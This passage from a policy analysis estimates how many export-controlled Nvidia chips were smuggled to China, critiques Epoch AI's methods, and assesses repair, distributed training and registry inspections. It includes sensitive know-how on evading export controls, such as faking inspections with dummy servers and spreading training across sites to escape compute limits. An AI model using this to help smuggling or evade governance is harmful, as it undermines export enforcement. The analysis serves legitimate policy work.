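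Epoch AI's published median for this side is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At the same two rates, reaching 530,000 would require about 166,000 H100e to have arrived in the listed cases, instead of 191,000. The difference may arise because the simulation draws low values for Megaspeed more often than high ones. A simulation's median also need not match the result calculated from each input's middle value, particularly when some inputs have hard limits such as zero or 100%.

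### What the detection rate does to the total

The detection rate is the least certain input and has the largest effect on the result. The table below repeats the simplified calculation, in H100e, for four detection rates and four readings of the listed cases.

| What arrived in the listed cases | 10% detected | 25% detected | 60% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (282,000) | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 380,000 | 280,000 |
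| Middle values (191,000) | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 260,000 | 190,000 |
| Middle values, nothing from Megaspeed (136,000) | 1.1 million | 430,000 | 180,000 | 140,000 |
| As above, but only the $510 million that prosecutors specify for Super Micro (59,000) | 470,000 | 190,000 | 79,000 | 59,000 |

Moving from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight, and reading the cases in the strictest way instead of the most generous divides it by almost five.

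Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the note's range, because its figures fit a lognormal distribution, a common way to model an uncertain rate. In that distribution, the ratio of the median to the low end equals the ratio of the high end to the median, and both ratios are about 2.45 in the note. With 80% as the high end, the median would have been about 28%. The difference hardly affects the central estimate, but it changes the low end of the total, which is 260,000 H100e at 60% detection and 190,000 at 80%, using the middle values.

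Epoch AI based the 25% figure on an analogy with other crimes. Authorities are estimated to detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and Epoch AI reasoned that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because it involves false accounts. The analogy is sensible, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as likely to be caught as tax evaders.

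Using a single detection rate also assumes that a suitcase of A100s is as likely to be found as a $2.5 billion scheme, which is surely easier to find. If investigators detect half of the chips moved through schemes the size of Super Micro or Megaspeed, but only a tenth of the rest, the total is about 500,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median. Small operations would then account for nearly half of the total, compared with about a sixth under a uniform rate. These two splits call for different enforcement and imply very different numbers of chips in any one buyer's hands.

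It is also odd to hold the rate fixed as new cases appear, because the estimate would rise even if prosecutors had only become better at catching smugglers. Each H100e in a new case adds 3.2 H100e to the total (0.80 ÷ 0.25), so an indictment covering 10,000 H100e would raise the estimate by 32,000.

The Information has alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The allegation came after Epoch AI's April 2026 list. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify it, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. If the allegation is true, involves only chips not already counted and concerns shipments before 2026, keeping the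 detection rate fixed would add as many as 770,000 H100e to Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000, more than doubling it. Alternatively, the estimate could still be right and the detection rate would be about 50%. The second explanation seems more reasonable, since such a large network would be a big part of what investigators had missed.

### Epoch AI's second method: counting sellers

Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, largely following Grunewald and Fist's approach. In summer 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI's 90% range is 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists counted them. Its 95% range for sales per vendor is 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

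The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor in 2024, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without going through the open market, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the total (57% to 96%). Dividing by 0.82 gives about 145,000 chips. This is close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000, which is unsurprising because the two estimates use mostly the same inputs.

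The simple product leaves out the largest sellers. If typical sales might be anywhere from 204 to 12,000, a few vendors near the top can sell more than all the small ones combined, so the average is well above the middle value. Epoch AI allowed for even larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in that period, nearly $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

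Epoch AI converts that $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. If smugglers had kept up the same pace all year, they would have moved about 96,000 chips, which is roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the rest of that estimate is inferred.

The estimate based on resellers' sales has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This method could count some chips more than once, since most of the sellers whom journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors. If a server passes through two of the vendors in the count, its chips are included in both vendors' sales. If that were typical, the true total would be half as large.

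### Combining the two

Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 H100e is a weighted average of the diversion estimate (530,000) and the resale estimate (700,000). Epoch gives diversion more weight because indictments list specific quantities, yet the headline figure is closer to the resale estimate.

Epoch AI's headline figure is higher than an average of the two simulations' medians because Epoch AI averaged their individual results instead. Suppose each simulation is equally likely to give 300, 500 or 900, so that each has a median of 500. The nine equally likely pairs have averages of 300, 400, 400, 500, 600, 600, 700, 700 and 900. The median of these is 600, because the high value is further from the middle than the low one. This effect, which Epoch AI acknowledges, must account for at least 45,000 H100e of the headline figure, since even weighting the two medians equally gives only 615,000.

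Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, the probability of a result as low as 300 falls from one in three to one in nine. Epoch AI's combined 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a low end above that of either side. This would be justified if the two sides' errors were independent. But both sides depend on newspaper investigations, some of the same sales appear in both, and Epoch AI can't say how much of the $1 billion that the Financial Times found came from the Super Micro scheme. If the two sides tend to be wrong in the same direction, the low end should be nearer 200,000. Epoch AI therefore seems too confident in stating that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000.

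| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast | 2025 | 5,500 (150–200,000) | – |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
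| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI compiled all the figures in the table except the forecast. They differ slightly from the rounded numbers in the text, and the medians for two individual years don't add up exactly to the median for the two years combined.

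Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e, but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or B300s, which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after models, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The changing mix also explains much of the growth in smuggled computing power, which tripled from 2024 to 2025 by Epoch AI's figures, while the number of chips rose by about two-thirds.

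### How much the agreement is worth

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Grunewald helped write three of the studies, including the original IAPS report, and Fist helped write two. Zakaria took his 2024 figure from them, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from them, and all three men commented on Epoch AI's draft. The estimates also draw on many of the same news stories. If a boastful broker misled The New York Times or The Information in 2024, the mistake could have passed into every estimate since.

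Courts also haven't tested most of the evidence. The smuggling Hao Global admitted to accounts for 1,776 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list, or 0.6%. Sun's guilty plea doesn't establish how many chips the Super Micro scheme sent to China. Double counting within the list is a smaller problem. Some of the smaller brokers may have sold servers from the larger schemes, but the three who gave journalists the largest numbers account for only about 3% of the total.

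Of the large entries, Megaspeed's has the weakest evidence. Grunewald reports that Nvidia, after its first count, said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's GPUs, but didn't say how many there were. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Until someone publishes a count by serial number, zero to 50,000 remains a fair range for the number of chips smuggled.

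Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on brokers or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but can declare the servers honestly in China, where importing them is legal. At the Super Micro servers' average price of about $31,000 per GPU, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 100,000 GPUs, more than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for all routes.

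Trade records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a port or officials in each country classify them differently. The gap therefore doesn't prove that 100,000 GPUs went through Malaysia, but it is hard to reconcile with a national total of a few thousand, and it makes the lower rows of the detection table less plausible.

Seizures, by contrast, are a poor guide to the total. Malaysian customs officers have linked one suspected network to at least five cases involving more than $25 million worth of seized chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The two largest seizures, in June and October 2026, involved 102 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is 816 GPUs, or about one day of smuggling at Epoch AI's rate for 2025.

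### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia responded to these estimates by saying there was no evidence of any diversion. Huang said so in May 2025, and in a Bloomberg interview that November he said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia also argued that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit" (quoted by Grunewald and Fist).

The denial became harder to maintain in late 2026. On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had built a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, to whom it had lawfully shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The serial numbers are better evidence than a broker's claim, though they account for only one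 rack, a tiny quantity.

The next day, House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). He repeated this in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

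Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had never knowingly diverted its technology, and that chips reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, and that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. This is hard to reconcile with his claim a month earlier that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

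Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Jensen Huang whether smugglers had been diverting chips when he denied it in 2025. Huang answered only about Megaspeed, saying that, based on investigations done at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He would not answer yes or no when asked whether his earlier statements about the company were true, insisting that he had "made statements that were truthful" (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His answer gave Nvidia's belief about one customer, which is much narrower than a finding of "no diversion" anywhere.

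Huang's testimony is strong evidence that chips have been smuggled, because he was speaking under oath and against his company's interest. But he gave no quantity, so it doesn't help determine whether the total is closer to 200,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

### Estimates that reach into 2026

Epoch AI's model stops at the end of 2025. The only later national total comes from SemiAnalysis, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. The figure excludes export-compliant chips such as the H20 and H800. SemiAnalysis derived it from a model that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, but did not publish the number of chips or how it converted chips into power. It claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

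Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips itself, dividing by the power rating of a single chip. That gives 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each. These are equivalent to about 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100s (H100e), or three to six times Epoch AI's median. But chips use only part of a data centre's electricity. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of each server and the cooling, there could be about half as many chips, or 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e. The low end would fall within Epoch AI's range even if no chips were smuggled in 2026.

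SemiAnalysis's figure deserves some weight because it seems to come from a different method, but it deserves much less weight than a study whose steps anyone can check.

A rough projection from Epoch AI's figures is similar to the lower reading. If smugglers brought in as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, the total at the end of the year would be about 1.1 million H100e. If arrests and tighter checks halved the flow, it would be about 900,000. If the flow tripled again, as it did between 2024 and 2025, the total would be 2.1 million. Epoch AI thought that the breakup of several large operations might reduce smuggling. The November licence rule reportedly led Nvidia to tell its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, but it came too late to affect most of the year. Licensed sales have probably not reduced demand for smuggled chips much. Grunewald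 estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025.

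## Turning smuggled chips into a training cluster

The chips smuggled into China through 2025 roughly matched SpaceXAI's total computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate. But SpaceXAI had put 200,000 GPUs into one machine, Colossus, in Memphis, while the smuggled chips went to many buyers in separate deals. A laboratory could use them for one large training run only if someone gathered them in one place or made the scattered sites work together.

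### Lots and buyers

Known deals range from six chips to about 80,000. The table shows how many deals of each size a laboratory would need to collect 10,000 H100e, roughly what a Chinese developer somewhat behind the frontier used for research in 2025.

| Reported or alleged lot | GPUs | Deals needed for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| B300s in China Telecom's network | 32 | 125 |
| H200s in the Janford Realtor case | At least 50 | Up to 200 |
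| Typical orders at one Chinese vendor, 2024 | 200–300 | 33–50, if H100s |
| H200 servers at a Shanghai data centre | About 256 | 39 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 6 |
| A broker called Mike | 4,800 | 2 |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | Less than 1 |

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* is the source for the B300s. Lava, an Israeli security firm, spotted them through Nvidia's monitoring software but could not tell where they were. The Janford lot was one of several. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* also mentions batches of H100s and ten HP supercomputers.

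The size of a deal does not show how many chips one buyer ended up with. Prosecutors say the Super Micro servers reached China through a network of brokers, who may have split them among many customers. A rich company could also buy from several brokers.

A data centre in Shanghai gives a rare view of where chips end up. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, draws on documents that two companies filed when they borrowed against their equipment. The documents list about 330 GPUs, housed in the GB300 rack that Gigabyte later confirmed it had built, a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers. One of the companies also received an $11 million shipment in May 2025, declared as storage equipment at $264,108 a unit. That price fits servers with Hopper chips (the H100's generation), so the shipment may have held about 42 servers with some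 330 GPUs, possibly including the H200s in the loan documents.

Local media say the Shanghai site is designed for up to 800,000 servers, but the hardware Bloomberg could identify would fill a single large room. The site may hold far more than the loan papers list, because they cover only equipment that the companies pledged as collateral.

The buyers also hold different generations of chip, and some have recently returned to older ones. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming GPUs for AI work. If such a server holds the usual eight chips, the top price works out to about $33,000 per H100e, more than the roughly $28,000 Hao Global paid for each of its much newer GPUs.

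Mixing chip generations wastes the faster chips, because they have to wait for the slowest at every step. If 500 A100s and 500 H100s get equal shares of the work, the H100s sit idle about two-thirds of the time. The thousand chips then do the work of about 320 H100s instead of a possible 660. Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the slower chips less work.

### Servers, links and power

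Smugglers mostly move complete servers, which already have fast links between the GPUs inside them. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other GPUs in its server. The buyer also needs fast links between servers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second or more as standard in modern data centres. At one such link per GPU, a buyer of 1,000 H100s needs 1,000 network ports, plus switches and cables.

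Ordinary internet lines are too slow to replace these links. In training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the chips have to share adjustments to 405 billion parameters after each step, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 400-gigabit ports can send that much in about two seconds. A 100-megabit line would need 18 hours, so the exchanges alone would take about 2,000 years over the run's roughly one million steps.

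Storage is less of an obstacle. Ordinary disks can hold Llama's training text and saved copies of the partly trained model, which are about 5 terabytes each. But the disks must write these copies fast enough to avoid leaving the GPUs idle.

Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That figure is about right for H100s, since an eight-H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before cooling and network equipment. The table applies the 1.5-kilowatt figure to three sizes of cluster. Its last two columns use the failure rate from Meta's Llama run, explained below.

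| H100s in one cluster | Servers | Power | Interruptions in 90 days | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 1.5 MW | 43 | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 15 MW | 430 | 5 hours |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 150 MW | 4,300 | 30 minutes |

For the same amount of AI computing, servers with A100s draw about twice as much electricity as servers with H100s, while servers with B200s draw little more than half as much as those with H100s. A cluster built from older chips therefore needs a larger grid connection and gives off more heat.

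Nearly all that electricity becomes heat. Fans can cool H100 servers, but the newest racks need liquid cooling, which takes pipes, pumps and people who can maintain them. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and is about the size of a very large fridge. The rack in Shanghai shows that they can reach China, although Jensen Huang once claimed such racks were too big to smuggle.

Electricity costs are unlikely to deter anyone. A thousand H100s would use about $1 million of electricity a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chips cost $28 million at Hao Global's price. Such a cluster draws about as much power as a large office building. China also has idle data centres, according to the ChinaTalk analysis that CSIS endorsed, so an owner may be able to rent space instead of building it. By contrast, a 150-megawatt site is a major construction project and much harder to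 hide.

### Repairs without Nvidia

In July 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that data centres assembled from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". In the full statement, quoted in Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025), Nvidia added that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. Nvidia later called smuggling a "nonstarter" for the same reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a "dead end", which The Next Web (2026) interpreted as a message to Washington as well as to buyers.

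Large clusters break down often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or one for about every 50,000 GPU-hours. Rahman counts them all as hardware failures, though Meta attributed only about 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta restarted the run from a saved copy each time and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

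At this rate, 1,000 GPUs running all year would suffer about 170 interruptions. If each one ruined a GPU, the owner would lose 17% of the chips. The real loss should be lower, because many faults disappear after a restart or come from a cable, a switch or the software. Smuggled chips could fail more often than Meta's, especially if they are old or smugglers handled them roughly.

Chinese repair shops can replace some of Nvidia's service. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found around a dozen small companies offering repairs. Two of them said the repairs were mostly on H100s and A100s. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* reports that one company handles up to 500 chips a month and has a 256-server test area that imitates data-centre conditions. Another repairs up to 200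 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price.

Together those two companies can process 8,400 chips a year. Even if interruptions occurred at Meta's rate and each one sent a GPU for repair, the companies could maintain about 49,000 GPUs. Repairs would cost the owner 1.7% of the purchase price a year, or about 5% at triple the failure rate. The shops also don't depend entirely on new parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repairers in China who salvage components from dead boards.

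The known repair trade is strongest in older chips. A technician who can fix an H100 board may not be able to fix a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 Blackwell chips work as one unit, and these racks make up a growing share of what smugglers sell. Nvidia's argument is also stronger for very large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, engineers have to find and isolate a fault every half hour, and the manufacturer's help is valuable when the cause is hard to identify.

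The economic half of Nvidia's claim depends on the buyer's alternatives. Epoch AI lists one broker, Leslie Zhou, who resold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, and another, Mike, who resold $180 million worth for $230 million. A buyer who pays up to double is worse off than one who can order from Nvidia. But a Chinese company that needs Blackwell chips at home has no lawful way to buy them, so it must weigh the premium against renting abroad, using Huawei's chips or doing without.

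Chinese lenders seem to think the hardware keeps its value. The Shanghai companies raised 96 million yuan on the GB300 rack and 90 million in the deal that disclosed the GB200 server. A third company borrowed 200 million yuan against other restricted Nvidia chips. Lenders would be reluctant to accept such collateral if the machines usually became worthless after the first serious fault.

Several recent models may also have been trained on clusters of this kind. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* finds numerical traces of Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. From the models' size and training data, it estimates that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 GPUs for two to three months, equivalent to about 1,250 to 7,500 H100s. A single large broker could supply that many. But the method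 shows only the type of chip used, so the chips could have been in a rented data centre in Malaysia.

A well-funded buyer can therefore run a cluster of a few thousand H100s without official support, though at added cost. Nvidia's claim is more plausible for a frontier-sized cluster of Blackwell racks, because nobody has publicly shown that an owner can run one without the manufacturer's support.

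### How separate sites can train one model

A developer with chips in several places can try to train a single model across all of them. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site loads an identical copy of the model and takes a different part of the training data.
2. The site trains its copy for many steps, perhaps 50, without contacting the others.
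3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round, compresses those changes and sends them out.
4. A shared program averages the changes from all the sites and uses the result to update the model. Every site loads the new version and starts the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. After 50 steps it is 1.20 at one site and 1.10 at another. With a simple average, both sites begin the next round at 1.15.

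Exchanging changes to the model every 50 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 50-fold, and recent compression methods cut it about another 150-fold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, compression shrinks each exchange from 810 gigabytes to 5.4, which a 100-megabit line can send in about seven minutes. Newer versions of the method let the chips keep training while the changes are being sent.

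When sites communicate less, their copies of the model diverge. Each copy is adjusted to fit its own site's data, and the average of two good sets of parameters can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to descending two parallel valleys, where the midpoint may lie on the hill between them. The problem grows with the number of sites and shrinks as the model gets larger.

Slow or unequal equipment causes further losses. In a test with four mixed groups of GPUs, *GeoMesh* (2026) found that GPUs were idle for up to 86.7% of the running time, with 65.8 percentage points spent waiting for the network and 20.9 waiting for slower GPUs. If the sites stop waiting for each other, some of the model updates they send are out of date. In the same study, a method of this kind made the model's text predictions 11.7% worse on a standard measure. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*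 (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that, according to Rahman, lets sites work independently and tolerates mixed chips and some failures.

### What developers have demonstrated

Public training runs over the internet are still small. The largest that Rahman found using this family of methods is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72.7 billion parameters that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Volunteers could join without approval. Their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so the network slowed training very little. The model was trained on less text than Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and roughly matched its performance. Differences in data and training recipes make the comparison inexact.

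Another run, Psyche Consilience, is training a 40-billion-parameter model. An earlier one, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. By the usual formula, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute, which was about a fortieth of what GPT-4's run used and a thousandth of what Grok 4's used. About 155 H100s in one building could have supplied Covenant-72B's compute in 90 days.

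Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate what larger runs would take. In its deliberately harsh main scenario, each site has at most 16 H100e, and most sites communicate over ordinary 100-megabit lines. The 16 H100e limit is there because Rahman is testing a proposed treaty that would require larger clusters to register. The developer has up to two years to complete the run.

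| Training compute after losses from scattering | Sites | Share of computing that survives scattering | Equivalent compute in one cluster with a well-chosen model size | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 60% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 26% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
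| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Drift causes most of the loss in the third column. The loss from compression is only about 1%, while the loss from waiting many steps between exchanges is 2% to 10%. The share rises again in the last row because pairs of sites split one model between them, which requires a different way of training.

The fourth column includes another deduction because a site with 16 GPUs has little memory, so the developer has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman considers this deduction too severe for moderate cases, since developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to run. The last row is well beyond moderate, with about 50 times the ideal amount of data. In that row, some 75,000 H100s working for two years would produce a model no better than one trained with GPT-4's compute. About 6,800 H100s in one building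 could supply that compute in 90 days, using about a ninetieth of the chip-time.

Rahman chose the two-year limit for a world in which a treaty has slowed AI progress. A developer trying to keep up with today's frontier would have to finish training in about four and a half months, which would require at least five times as many chips and raise the cost in the last row to about $20 billion.

The simulator's results for hundreds of sites are also extrapolations, because Rahman fitted its main assumptions to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Its assumption of enough fresh training data may be too generous at the largest scale. Other assumptions are cautious, and Covenant-72B did better than some of them implied.

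### Whether scattered clusters can reach the frontier

Smuggled clusters could be larger than Rahman's sites. A site with 1,000 GPUs has enough memory for a large model, which reduces drift and avoids most of the fourth column's deduction. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Each site would draw about 7.5 megawatts.

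Better connections help too. With lines of one gigabit a second, Rahman's simulator needs 16 sites to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and keeps 82% of the computing. Applying these percentages to larger sites gives a rough idea of what scattering would cost a frontier developer. To match the 250,000 H100e that GPT-6 Astra's run seems to have used:

- 16 sites that keep 82% would need about 305,000 H100e in total.
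- 34 sites that keep 37% would need about 680,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.
- 625 sites that keep 15% would need about 1.6 million, close to the top of Epoch AI's range.

In the first two scenarios, each site would hold nearly 20,000 H100e and draw about 30 megawatts. Only the Super Micro and Megaspeed smuggling cases involve enough chips to fill one such site. If the 660,000 H100e were instead split into 660 clusters of 1,000, training across all of them would be equivalent to using only about 100,000 H100s in one place, fewer than the 160,000 needed for Grok 4. This estimate may be too low, because a larger model would lose less to drift, but nobody has tested the method with nearly that many sites.

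Large sites also finish each round sooner than small ones, so they need faster connections. A site with a thousand times as many GPUs could need up to a thousand times the bandwidth, unless it processes more data in each step. A site with 20,000 H100e would need leased fibre rather than an office internet line. Rahman cites an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov which found it technically feasible to join 23 large data centres, totalling 10 gigawatts, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. *GeoPipe* (2025), however, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical. Its own test used an optical network that avoids data loss, but joined only 64 Huawei Ascend chips across three data centres.

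Separate owners cause problems that an averaging method can't solve. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that institutions keep their GPUs behind firewalls and use incompatible software that no single operator controls. Their chips also differ in design and memory. Volunteers agreed to run the same software for Covenant-72B, but companies that paid double for their chips probably have their own uses for them. A laboratory would have to buy their clusters or rent them for months, unless a government ordered the owners to cooperate.

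A few dozen large, well-connected sites under one owner might therefore support a frontier training run, though they would need roughly 1.2 to 2.7 times as many chips as a single cluster. Hundreds of small clusters with different owners could not realistically do so with current methods.

Small clusters are much more useful for the work around the final training run than for the run itself. Many experiments fit on a few hundred GPUs at one site. Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide, because separate machines can generate attempts at problems without communicating constantly. A company that controlled ten clusters of 1,000 GPUs could run different experiments on each with almost no loss of efficiency, and save its largest cluster for the final run.

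## What inspections and surveillance can detect at each scale

Investigators can look for smuggled chips where the buyer claimed to install them, or where the chips ended up. Both searches get harder as the number of chips falls, and become impractical at quantities that would still be enough for most military work.

### How many chips to inspect

CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample. Suppose N chips are missing from a stock of S. A chip picked at random is where it should be with probability 1 − N/S, so the chance that n inspections all find the chip in place is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have confidence p of finding at least one gap, BIS must bring that chance down to 1 − p, which gives:

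inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million in 2023, and the stock has grown a great deal since. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The table gives the number of inspections needed for 90% confidence at each stock size.

| Chips missing | Stock of 1 million | Stock of 20.2 million |
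|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 464 |
| 10,000 | 229 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 46,500 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 465,000 |

The 20.2 million include chips inside the United States, which BIS would not need to inspect. If half the chips are abroad, the figures for today's stock halve. But CNAS wanted 90% confidence for every six-month period, which doubles the number of inspections per year.

Random inspections are good at showing that smuggling is happening somewhere, but much worse at catching a particular smuggler. If smugglers took 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, and a registry had listed them all, about 100 honest inspections would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Having the same chance of finding one of Hao Global's 1,776 GPUs missing would have taken about 26,000 inspections.

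The formula holds only if the registry is complete, BIS picks chips at random, and inspectors can tell whether a chip is there. The faked inspection alleged in the Super Micro case would violate the last condition, because dummy servers with genuine serial-number stickers would make missing chips count as present. If smugglers can fake nine out of ten missing chips, a loss of 10,000 looks like a loss of 1,000 and takes ten times as many inspections to find, and if they can fake all of them, inspections cannot detect the loss.

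CNAS's scheme would be harder to cheat than a warehouse visit. Every two weeks, BIS would pick random chips from the registry and give their owners short notice to mail them to one of about 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip for tampering, plug it into a scanner to read its ID, and return it within a day or two. A smuggler could not pass that test by moving a sticker, and would have to get the real chip back from China before the deadline. But mailing a GPU is much less practical when it is part of a liquid-cooled rack of 72.

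Chips also disappear for innocent reasons, so a missing chip justifies investigating its owner but doesn't prove a crime. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100s fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, about a million of today's chips would fail annually. If owners forgot to report 1% of those failures, 10,000 registered chips would be unaccounted for even without any smuggling.

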